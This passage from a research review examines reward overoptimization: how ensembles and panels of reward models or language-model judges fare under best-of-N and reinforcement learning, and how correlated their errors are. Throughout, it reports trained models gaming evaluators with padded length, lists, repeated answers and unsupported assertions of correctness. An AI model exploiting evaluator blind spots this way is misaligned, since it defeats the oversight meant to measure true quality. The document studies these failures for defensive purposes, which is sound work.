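The minimum works less well for good outputs, because a single large negative error is enough to give one a low score, and such an error is about ten times as likely with ten proxies as with one. The median goes badly wrong only if five proxies have large errors in the same direction, so it protects less against overrating than the minimum does, but more against underrating.

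Taking the minimum also does little to strengthen a KL penalty. Suppose that a policy again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an output with an error above one million, this time on the minimum of ten proxies. Such outputs had a probability of 10^−180 under the original policy, but the new policy's divergence from it is still only about 0.04 nats. Ordinary training would never sample an output that rare, but the penalty would not stop an optimizer that could find one another way.

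A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post suggested that enough independent evaluations would smooth out heavy tails by the central limit theorem. This is correct if the search is fixed, the panel grows and a is above 1, because the factor k^(1−a) then tends to zero. But the panel may have to be very large. Suppose P(X > x) equals 1/x³ for every x above 1.26, so that a single judge's error has a standard deviation of about 2.2. With a pool of a million candidates, a developer needs about 310 judges to expect fewer than one candidate with a mean error above that standard deviation. A pool of a billion requires about 9,800 judges. Under the selection bound for normal errors, 28 and 42 judges respectively were enough to keep the expected overstatement within one standard deviation.

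The suggestion fails if the search grows while the panel stays fixed. The central limit theorem describes the centre of the distribution of the mean error, and the region where the normal approximation works widens only gradually as the panel grows. A large enough search always gets past that region, into a tail that has the same exponent as the tail of a single proxy's error.

Tails between the normal and the power law also keep their basic form. Zhang and colleagues show that if P(X > x) falls roughly as exp(−x^θ), the largest of N errors grows as (log N)^(1/θ). For normal errors θ is 2, which gives the √(log N) in the bound by Afrin and Shihab. When a pool grows from a thousand to a million, the largest error grows by about 41 percent if θ = 2, about fourfold if θ = ½, and tenfold for a power law with a = 3. With θ = ½, the minimum of ten errors has a tail of exp(−10√x), which is far smaller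 than exp(−√x) but still heavier than any exponential.

### When more proxies delay divergence and when they prevent it

Whether a panel prevents failure or only delays it depends on how the tail of the aggregate error compares with the tail of V. If V is bounded or light-tailed, no finite panel of proxies with power-law errors prevents failure. Even the minimum has a power-law tail, with exponent ka, so the theorem by Kwa and colleagues applies and V eventually returns to its average. With standard normal V and the errors from the example above, the largest error overtakes the largest true value at a pool of about 10 candidates for one proxy, about 7,500 for the mean of ten, and more than 10^25 for the minimum of ten. No best-of-N search will draw that many candidates, but a search that learns from earlier scores may fail with fewer.

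If V has a power-law tail with exponent b, taking the minimum of the k proxies can prevent the failure. Once ka exceeds b, very high scores come mostly from true value, and more search keeps improving the result. Averaging the proxies cannot prevent the failure, because the mean error has tail exponent a for every finite k. If one proxy fails because its errors have a heavier tail than V, the average of a thousand such proxies eventually fails too.

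If a = 3 and b = 6.5, extreme selection on one proxy returns V to its average. With three proxies, the minimum error has an exponent of 9, and nearly all of the highest-scoring outputs are truly excellent. With two, the exponent is 6. As the threshold rises a hundredfold, the share of passing outputs that are truly excellent falls tenfold, but each of those is worth about 100 times as much, so the average V still rises tenfold. This is why the theorem requires V's tail to be lighter by more than a linear factor. If ka lies between b − 1 and b, the average keeps rising even though almost every selected output is ordinary.

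For light-tailed errors that depend on V, more proxies can also either delay the failure or remove it. In the example where only mediocre outputs have errors, suppose k judges make such errors independently given V. The variance of their mean error is 4/k. With five or more judges, this is below the variance of V, so excellent outputs eventually dominate the high scores and V again rises without limit. In the case of correct and wrong answers, averaging the scores of k independent judges divides both standard deviations by √k but leaves wrong answers with the wider spread. The turning point therefore remains for any number of judges, but it moves from N* to (N*)^k, or from about 3,000 to 8 × 10^13 with four judges.

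All of these gains require the large errors to be independent. If every proxy shares an error with tail exponent s, the minimum also contains that error, so the minimum's exponent cannot exceed s however many proxies the developer adds. With a = 3 and s = 6, two proxies give an exponent of 6, and adding more does not raise it.

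## How independent the errors of real evaluators are

Panels work well only to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Researchers test whether real evaluators do this by giving many language models the same questions, with known answers, and counting how often the models are wrong on the same ones.

### Nine judges and a hundred annotators

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026) covers nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge labeled 1,000 items from each of three collections, with equal shares of items on which people agreed closely, moderately and poorly. In two collections, the judges decided whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose between two possible explanations. Every item has labels from 100 people, and the most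 common label counts as correct.

On the first collection, MNLI, individual judges were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of items. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 over the 36 possible pairs, which gives the ceiling of about 2.6 effective votes calculated earlier. All nine judges together provided 2.18 effective votes, and a panel of five already provided 1.96 on average. The full panel provided 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes on the other two collections, and 1.99 in a test in which the same judges picked the better of two responses.

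To measure how much this dependence lowers accuracy, the study simulated judges with the same error rates who vote independently. Each simulated judge had separate error rates for easy, medium and hard items, to allow for some items being difficult for everyone. The simulated majority was right on about 94 percent of MNLI items, but the real majority was right on only 72 percent, partly because of the 51 items, mentioned earlier, that all nine judges got wrong. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, so adding the other eight improved accuracy by almost nothing. On the other two collections, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer needs the correct answers to know which judge is best.

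Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9 percent) were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456. Weighting votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real and the simulated panels. Pairs of judges from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. But the three most similar pairs all came from different developers, and the closest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60.

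The study also reports 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective votes for human annotators on the three collections, roughly twice the models' figures. These annotators were simulated. For each item, a program drew ten labels at random from the 100 on record, so the simulated annotators have no personal habits that carry over from one item to the next. The same 100 labels also determine the correct answer. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading counts as correct, and nine models that read it properly all count as wrong. The comparison therefore shows that the models depart from the most common human answer together, but it does not show that ten real people's mistakes about the truth would be more independent than the models'.

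Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35 percent of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

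### When every model fails

An average correlation describes pairs of evaluators, but a developer who accepts only outputs that every evaluator approves needs to know how often all the evaluators fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more models.

The proof uses two imaginary pools of three models. In both pools, each model is wrong half the time, and any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time. The correlation between any two models' errors is therefore zero, as it would be for independent models.

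| Models that are wrong | Pool A | Pool B | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Exactly two | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| All three | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

The formula for the effective number of evaluators gives 3 for both pools. Yet the models in pool A never all fail on the same question, while those in pool B all fail on a quarter of the questions. Pool A does worse under majority voting, where the majority is wrong 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent in pool B. Which pool is safer therefore depends on how the developer combines the verdicts, and the developer can't identify the safer pool from the correlations alone.

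Chen then tested 67 models from 21 developers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2 percent. To estimate how many of these shared failures the pairwise correlations alone would produce, Chen assumed that a model fails when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a cutoff. Chen then set the correlations between the hidden scores to match how often pairs of models fail together. Under these assumptions, all 67 models would fail together on 2.1 percent of problems if every pair has the same correlation and 2.3 percent if each pair has its own, or about 7 problems instead of 17.

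With only 17 events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, but even the low end is above the predictions. The discrepancy also grows with the size of the pool, from nothing for two models to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Chen attributes this to a small group of problems that every model gets wrong. Adding models makes other joint failures rarer, but these remain, like the flaw that all proxies shared in the earlier example. The size of the discrepancy depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis, which correlated the models' right-or-wrong results instead of their hidden scores, gave a factor of 32.

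A mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure of all 67 models, so a few such mistakes could matter. Chen's test on competitive programming guards against this by including only problems with a known solution that passes the grader. All 18 models in that test failed on 5 of 63 problems.

The result was different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For each of 130 questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. Lucky guesses may account for much of this. If all 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that none would be right on a given question is about 3 in 10 million. When Chen removed the options and gave the questions to 18 models, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions. Five language models graded these answers by majority vote. The number of questions that all 18 failed would have been 3 under the most lenient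 way of combining the grades and 19 under the strictest.

The nine judges all failed on 51 items with three possible labels, so a fixed set of answer options does not always prevent joint failure. But a true-or-false verdict has only two options, and a low rate of joint failure among judges may be partly due to lucky guesses. A judge that guesses also rejects good answers, which makes it a poor safeguard.

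### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If models' errors become more alike as the models improve, the loss of independence could offset some of the benefit of using more accurate judges on a panel. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the models agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

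More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. In their HELM analysis, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. Having the same developer added only about 2 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

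similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of ten-option questions would agree on 81 percent of them. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

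The two studies are not fully separate confirmations, because both drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard. A less worrying explanation for the trend is that strong models have already solved the easy questions, so their remaining errors may fall mostly on questions with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Two strong models could then give the same wrong answer without having much else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that current measures treat all wrong options alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the main cause but does not rule out tempting options as an explanation.

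Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025, and later evidence on the trend is thin. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, while all possible panels of seven averaged 2.09. This fits the trend, but the panels differ by at most two judges. Chen's pool includes much newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Chen's results show that these models still fail together, but not whether joint failures have become more common.

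A judge's errors also depend on how similar it is to the model it grades. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-form answers as right or wrong without a key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. Judges that all resemble the model they grade are therefore likely to overrate the same answers, regardless of how correlated their errors are on other models' answers.

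### What agreement among judges cannot reveal

All these studies rely on an answer key. Without one, developers can't tell a shared error from the true value, because, as Afrin and Shihab proved in the result described earlier, counting the error as part of the true value changes no score. An invented example with three judges shows how large an undetected shared error can be.

| Answer | Scores | V in case 1 | Errors in case 1 | V in case 2 | Errors in case 2 |
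|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | −1, 0, 1 | 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | −1, 0, 1 | 9 | −4, −3, −2 |

In case 1, the judges make small errors that cancel, and A is the better answer. In case 2, B is much better, but all the judges overrate A and underrate B. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. Adding more judges does not help if their scores also fit both cases.

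Disagreement between the judges is no guide either. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part C and an independent, judge-specific part U_i. With k judges, the average variance of their scores for an answer is

(k − 1)/k × Var(U),

which does not depend on C at all. With four judges and Var(U) = 1, the average disagreement is 0.75 whether the variance of the shared error is 0 or 100. An uncertainty-penalized score therefore does nothing about the shared part. A high correlation between the judges' scores is ambiguous as well, because real differences in quality also make scores rise and fall together.

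### What an outside check must supply

To measure the error that judges share, a developer needs evidence of the same answers' true value from a source whose errors differ from the judges'. An exact test, such as comparing a number with the known solution, is ideal where one exists. But most checks are noisy, and Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single check looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

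Suppose the check reports V + η, where η is its own error. Subtracting this from judge i's score, V + X_i, gives X_i − η instead of X_i, so the same −η appears in every judge's measured error. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the judges' errors, it adds τ² to every variance and every covariance. For judges whose errors have variance σ² and true correlation ρ, the measured correlation is

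(ρσ² + τ²) / (σ² + τ²).

If four judges err independently and the check is as noisy as one of them, the measured correlation between their errors is 0.5. The panel then appears equivalent to 1.6 independent judges instead of 4. The check's noise does not change how much the judges disagree with one another, so comparing their scores does not reveal it.

This matters for an experiment in which Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. They measured each model's errors by subtracting their own ratings from the model's, and found an average correlation of about 0.65 between the models' errors. If that figure is accurate, an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent judges. But the researchers note that the human ratings are subjective, and some of the correlation may come from them. By the formula above, human errors with a standard deviation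 1.4 times the models' own would produce all of the correlation, even if the models erred independently.

A check can also make the panel look more independent than it is. If the check is another language model that makes the same mistakes as the judges, subtracting its score removes the shared part C.

Afrin and Shihab correct for noise by adding a second check. The developer measures one judge's error against the first check and another judge's error against the second. If the two checks' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the covariance between the two measurements equals the true covariance between the judges' errors. Preferably, the checks work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate model, because two similar models could share errors.

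Good checks proved hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two evaluator models from different families. The rank correlation was 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended, if anything, to rank answers in opposite orders. At least one of them must therefore be a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

Even with an exact test, limiting the estimate's sampling error can take a very large sample. Afrin and Shihab used pairs of answers to 80 mathematics problems, where one check was exact, to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the variance of the panel's error. Their typical estimate was 0.017, but the safety margin for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was useless. They would need about 100,000 pairs to reduce the margin to the size of the estimate.

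### Fixed questions and optimized outputs

Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, Chen, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* all measure shared errors on fixed questions. The largest gap in this evidence is that nobody selected those questions or answers for their ability to fool a panel. Much of the evidence also concerns how models answer questions themselves, which only roughly predicts how they would score someone else's answer.

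Evaluators' errors could be more or less correlated on optimized outputs than on fixed questions. The correlation could rise because a long search may find a rare flaw that the evaluators share, like the one-in-a-million flaw described earlier. But models may fail the same exam questions because they lack the same knowledge, while an optimizer may exploit quirks of tone or format that differ more from judge to judge, which would make the errors less correlated. Results on fixed questions cannot show which effect is larger.

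Afrin and Shihab come closer to the relevant case because they scored answers selected from pools of 32 written by small language models. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. However, they estimated that number on a separate calibration set, not on the winning answers. They also measured error against a single held-out reward model, and noise in that model could make the four look less independent than they are.

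Repeating the correlation measurements on winning outputs would not be enough to detect overrating. In the earlier example with a million candidates and four independent proxies, each proxy overrates the winner by 1.09 on average. Yet over many such searches, the correlation between two proxies' errors on the winner would be about −0.05, because a candidate that one proxy overrates heavily can win with slightly less overrating from the others. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the panel was working perfectly. To find the overrating, researchers would have to track the average difference between the winners' scores and an outside estimate of their true value as the optimization gets stronger.

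## What happens when systems are optimized against several evaluators

Gao and colleagues tracked true value in this way for a single reward model and found that it rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. Later studies repeated the experiment with several evaluators. Their results can be compared by whether the extra evaluators move the turning point, remove it, or reduce the loss after it.

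### The curve for one reward model

Collecting enough human ratings for such a curve would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true value. They used this "gold" model to label the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized a language model against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

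Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The gold score then followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes the effect that eventually reverses it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

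Under best-of-N, the gold score's slope is zero at its peak, d = α/(2β), and the score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

These formulas also show how easily a researcher can mistake delaying the decline for preventing it. Suppose the gold score peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to a pool of about 150 answers. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. A researcher who stopped at 60,000 answers would then see only a rising curve.

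Larger proxies and more training data both improved the results. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped mainly by lowering β. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier along the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

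The pattern also appears with newer judges that write out their reasoning before scoring. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model trained against one such judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 in that judge's ratings between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The paper cautions that this divergence between the judges does not establish that people would see a decline in quality.

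### Five reward models that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues repeated the synthetic design with ensembles of five reward models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels to approximate how often human raters disagree.

The best-of-N experiments drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or 8.4 nats. With clean labels, the gold score did not decline when answers were selected by the mean, the minimum or the uncertainty-penalized score, and it ended up to 30 percent higher than with a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75 percent, but selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score, while selecting by the minimum or the penalized score did not.

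The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized score reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing the gain. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and this stronger penalty prevented much of the possible gain.

Disagreement among the five members suggests why the cautious rules worked. Under noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the researchers optimized the mean, but only about 20 percent when they optimized the penalized score. Optimizing the mean had evidently led to answers that only some members overrated, and cautious rules help in that situation.

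This is still a weak test of diversity. All five members started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels. The seed changed only the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Averaging over seeds can therefore reduce random errors from training, but any error in the pretrained network or the labels is likely to remain in every member. The design also hides any errors that the proxies share with the gold model, which is itself a neural network trained on preferences. If both are biased toward long answers, the experiment counts the extra score from length as true value.

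Adding more members of this kind soon stops helping. Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gain from three members to four, but little from four to five. Even ensembles less diverse than theirs may be useful, though. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single network with three separate scoring layers avoided the decline that a standard reward model showed over 15 passes of reinforcement learning.

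Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this by training each ensemble member on data from a different round. These datasets differed far more than shuffled copies of one dataset. Averaging the members gave no significant gain over using the latest reward model alone. Combining members helped more when they had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

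### Reward models with different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made the ensemble members differ at an earlier stage, pretraining. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. The members of a five-model ensemble could differ in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

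The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing article summaries that agree with their source. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences, and those for the third learned to detect unsupported claims.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, where their accuracies had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they differed more clearly when used to select outputs. When a model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 higher than an average summary. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Models that shared the selector's pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much of its overrating, 0.25 compared with 0.53.

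During reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between the reward models' scores fell, especially under weak KL penalties and between models with different pretraining. This is some evidence that optimization makes evaluators' errors less alike, but the scores reflect real quality as well as error, and the researchers optimized against only one of the models.

Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger T5 reward model. When a single reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat the starting model's summary 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models fine-tuned with different seeds raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging the scores of five pretrained with different seeds raised it to 90 percent. For conversations, where the reward models picked from 32 responses, the figures were 77.9, 80.5 and 81.6 percent.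 Unlike in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, using the minimum score was generally no better than using the mean.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a separate model at each of several KL penalty weights. The table, calculated from their published scores for the mean, shows how far the larger model's score at the weakest penalty was below its highest score. "None" means the score was highest at the weakest penalty.

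| Task and size of each member | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.08 | 0.10 | None |
| Summaries, 3 billion | None | None | None |
| Conversations, 220 million | 1.78 | 1.46 | 0.53 |
| Conversations, 770 million | 0.32 | None | None |
| Conversations, 3 billion | 0.08 | None | None |

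With the smallest ensemble members, different pretraining cut the loss by roughly two thirds and moved the peak to a weaker penalty. With larger members, it removed the decline over the whole range. But making a single reward model larger also removed nearly all of the decline (first column), so an ensemble of small models is not obviously better than one large model.

The larger T5 model is also an imperfect measure of success, because it was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those preferences, to compare answers from the runs with 3 billion parameters. These comparisons confirmed that ensembles did better than single models, but also revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling at high KL divergence.

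Some hacks survived because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. Lists made up about 8 percent of answers in the preference data for conversations, but about half of answers after training against the ensemble of pretraining seeds. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. Article summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes. Ensembles brought only small gains on that task.

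The summaries that doubled in length came from the setting with 770-million-parameter ensemble members and the weakest penalty. The table shows no decline there for the ensemble of pretraining seeds. Either the longer summaries were better, or the larger T5 model shared the members' bias toward length. The second explanation is more plausible because people's preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The larger T5 model was trained on the same data as the members, so the lack of a measured decline is weak evidence that quality held up.

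Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse training examples. For outputs far from those examples, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimization can lead a model to produce such outputs.

### Panels of language models

Evaluators that differ only in their pretraining seeds still share an architecture and the same kind of data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) combined evaluators from different developers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Because GSM8K has known answers, they could track true accuracy without using it in training.

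When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost exactly as it did when training used the correct answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions repeatedly insisted, without support, that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or restated the final answer many times.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Averaging made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the same late collapse in accuracy. The researchers plot both collapses and describe both as late, but they give no step number for either, so the experiment does not provide a measurement of any delay.

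This result is more telling because averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule, under which one very low rating sharply reduces the combined score. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99 percent and the fourth puts it at 1 percent, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 31 percent, compared with 75 percent for the ordinary average. Even so, Rentschler and Roberts found that the trained model had rediscovered templates that most of the evaluators rated highly. The panel may also have been weak to begin with, since accuracy had declined late in training when SmolLM3 was the only evaluator.

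A small amount of outside information worked better than three extra evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the researchers showed the single evaluator the correct answer on 10 percent of the training prompts, and declined only slightly when they showed it the answer on 1 percent.

Splitting one judgement into many criteria does not prevent performance from declining under optimization. A rubric lists separate requirements for a good answer, and the reward depends on how many the answer meets. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the rubric score and the score on a harder, separate benchmark rose together at first. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then fell while the rubric score climbed to 72 percent. In a science experiment, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Because the benchmarks differed from the training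 tasks, poor transfer may explain part of these declines.

### A jury with a shared blind spot

Evaluators can also share a tendency to underrate good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The models earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". With lenient judges, the models learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers.

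Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included only 12 about such capitals that the models already answered correctly, and a majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of those answers. After training against this vote, the models were tested on former states that were not in the training set. One model refused to name 85 percent of the capitals it had named correctly before, and the other refused 95 percent. Training against individual judges had produced refusal rates of 53 to 98 percent. Strictness was only part of the cause. When the models were trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often, one stopped naming only 19 percent of these capitals and the other 50 percent.

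The vote failed because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases. Taking the minimum would be worse than voting, because a single judge could then reject a good answer.

Yue and Vance also found that the effects of wrongly accepting answers do not carry over to new questions if the errors follow no pattern. They built an artificial grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers. On the training questions, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of the trained model's wrong answers, so the model had learned which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36 percent, no better than chance. The effects of wrongly rejecting answers did carry over, even without a pattern. On one set of questions, the answer key rejected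 37 to 39 percent of correct answers, spread over all kinds of question. One model trained with this key refused 70 percent of new questions and scored slightly worse than before training.

These results complicate the case for averaging. Even with a single evaluator, scattered false approvals affect only the questions on which they occurred, so extra evaluators have less to correct. Scattered false rejections make the model generally reluctant to answer, and a panel could reduce them if its members reject different answers. Averaging does not remove a doubt about a whole category if the evaluators share it. Yue and Vance studied short factual answers and trained with a fairly strong KL penalty. They did not establish whether blind spots spread in the same way in longer writing.

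### Five judges and 32 answers

Afrin and Shihab provide the most carefully controlled comparison of panel sizes, though over a short range of optimization. They tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models on the same set of answers. A very small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and each panel picked one answer per problem. Comparing every panel of a given size avoids confusing the effect of size with the effect of including a particularly good reward model.

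On the 120 problems reserved for testing, the full panel overstated the value of its choice by 0.107 less than single judges did on average (95 percent interval 0.080 to 0.139). Its share of correct choices was 0.028 higher (95 percent interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more correct answers in 120. In an earlier audit with up to four judges, the overstatement also fell by a larger percentage than the loss of quality relative to the best available answer. For two small language models, the overstatement fell by 33 and 46 percent, and the loss of quality by 10 and 16 percent. That audit did not separate the effect of panel size from the effect of which judges were chosen.

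No method of combining the five judges' scores did reliably better than their mean. The published averages imply that 44 of the 120 test pools contained a correct answer. The mean selected a correct answer on 12 problems. The minimum, the uncertainty-penalized score and a mean weighted by the judges' error covariances each selected one on 13, a method that models shared causes of error did so on 11, and the best single judge did so on 9. Differences of one or two problems are too small to rank the methods.

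The weak generator limits what we can conclude from these results. Only 3 percent of its answers were correct, so most pools contained no good answer to select. All the results come from one type of task, and a pool of 32 is only 2.5 nats of optimization. Even an evaluator with a serious flaw might show no turning point over such a short range.

### What happened to the turning point

| Evaluators and optimization | Effect compared with one evaluator |
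|---|---|
| Five seeds, best-of-N up to 12,500 | No decline, except for the mean with noisy labels |
| Five seeds, reinforcement learning | Smaller decline under cautious rules, none after adding a small KL penalty |
| Five pretraining seeds, reinforcement learning | Later and smaller decline with small members, none with larger ones by the T5 measure |
| Four language models, long reinforcement learning | Same late collapse, with no measured delay |
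| Jury of five strict judges, reinforcement learning | Same lost category of answers |
| Five judges, best-of-32 | Less overstatement, but too little optimization to locate a turning point |

Coste and colleagues report the clearest successes, but these may hold only over the range they tested. If a single reward model peaked at 4 nats, lowering β by 31 percent would be enough to push the peak beyond their 8.4-nat limit. Their best-of-N curves are therefore consistent with overoptimization being either delayed or permanently prevented. Their reinforcement learning results are similarly uncertain because a KL penalty limits how far training goes. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did this without improving the underlying curve.

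The successes and failures differ partly in how researchers measured value. In both experiments where adding evaluators removed a decline, researchers used another reward model's scores as the true value. In the experiments that used known answers to mathematics or factual questions, the panel still failed. But those experiments also used different models, tasks and training lengths, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of measurement on the same training runs. A useful experiment would train against one evaluator and against several, measure each run against known answers, and report the step at which its performance starts to decline.

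### Which results each view predicted

Most of the gains are what supporters of averaging would expect. Larger panels overstated less, panels whose members had less similar errors helped more, and going beyond four or five similar members added little. The argument for averaging does not predict the decline in true value, because with independent normal errors true value keeps rising even under optimization against one proxy. It also does not predict the collapse against four evaluators, although Afrin and Shihab explicitly exclude repeated training from their guarantee.

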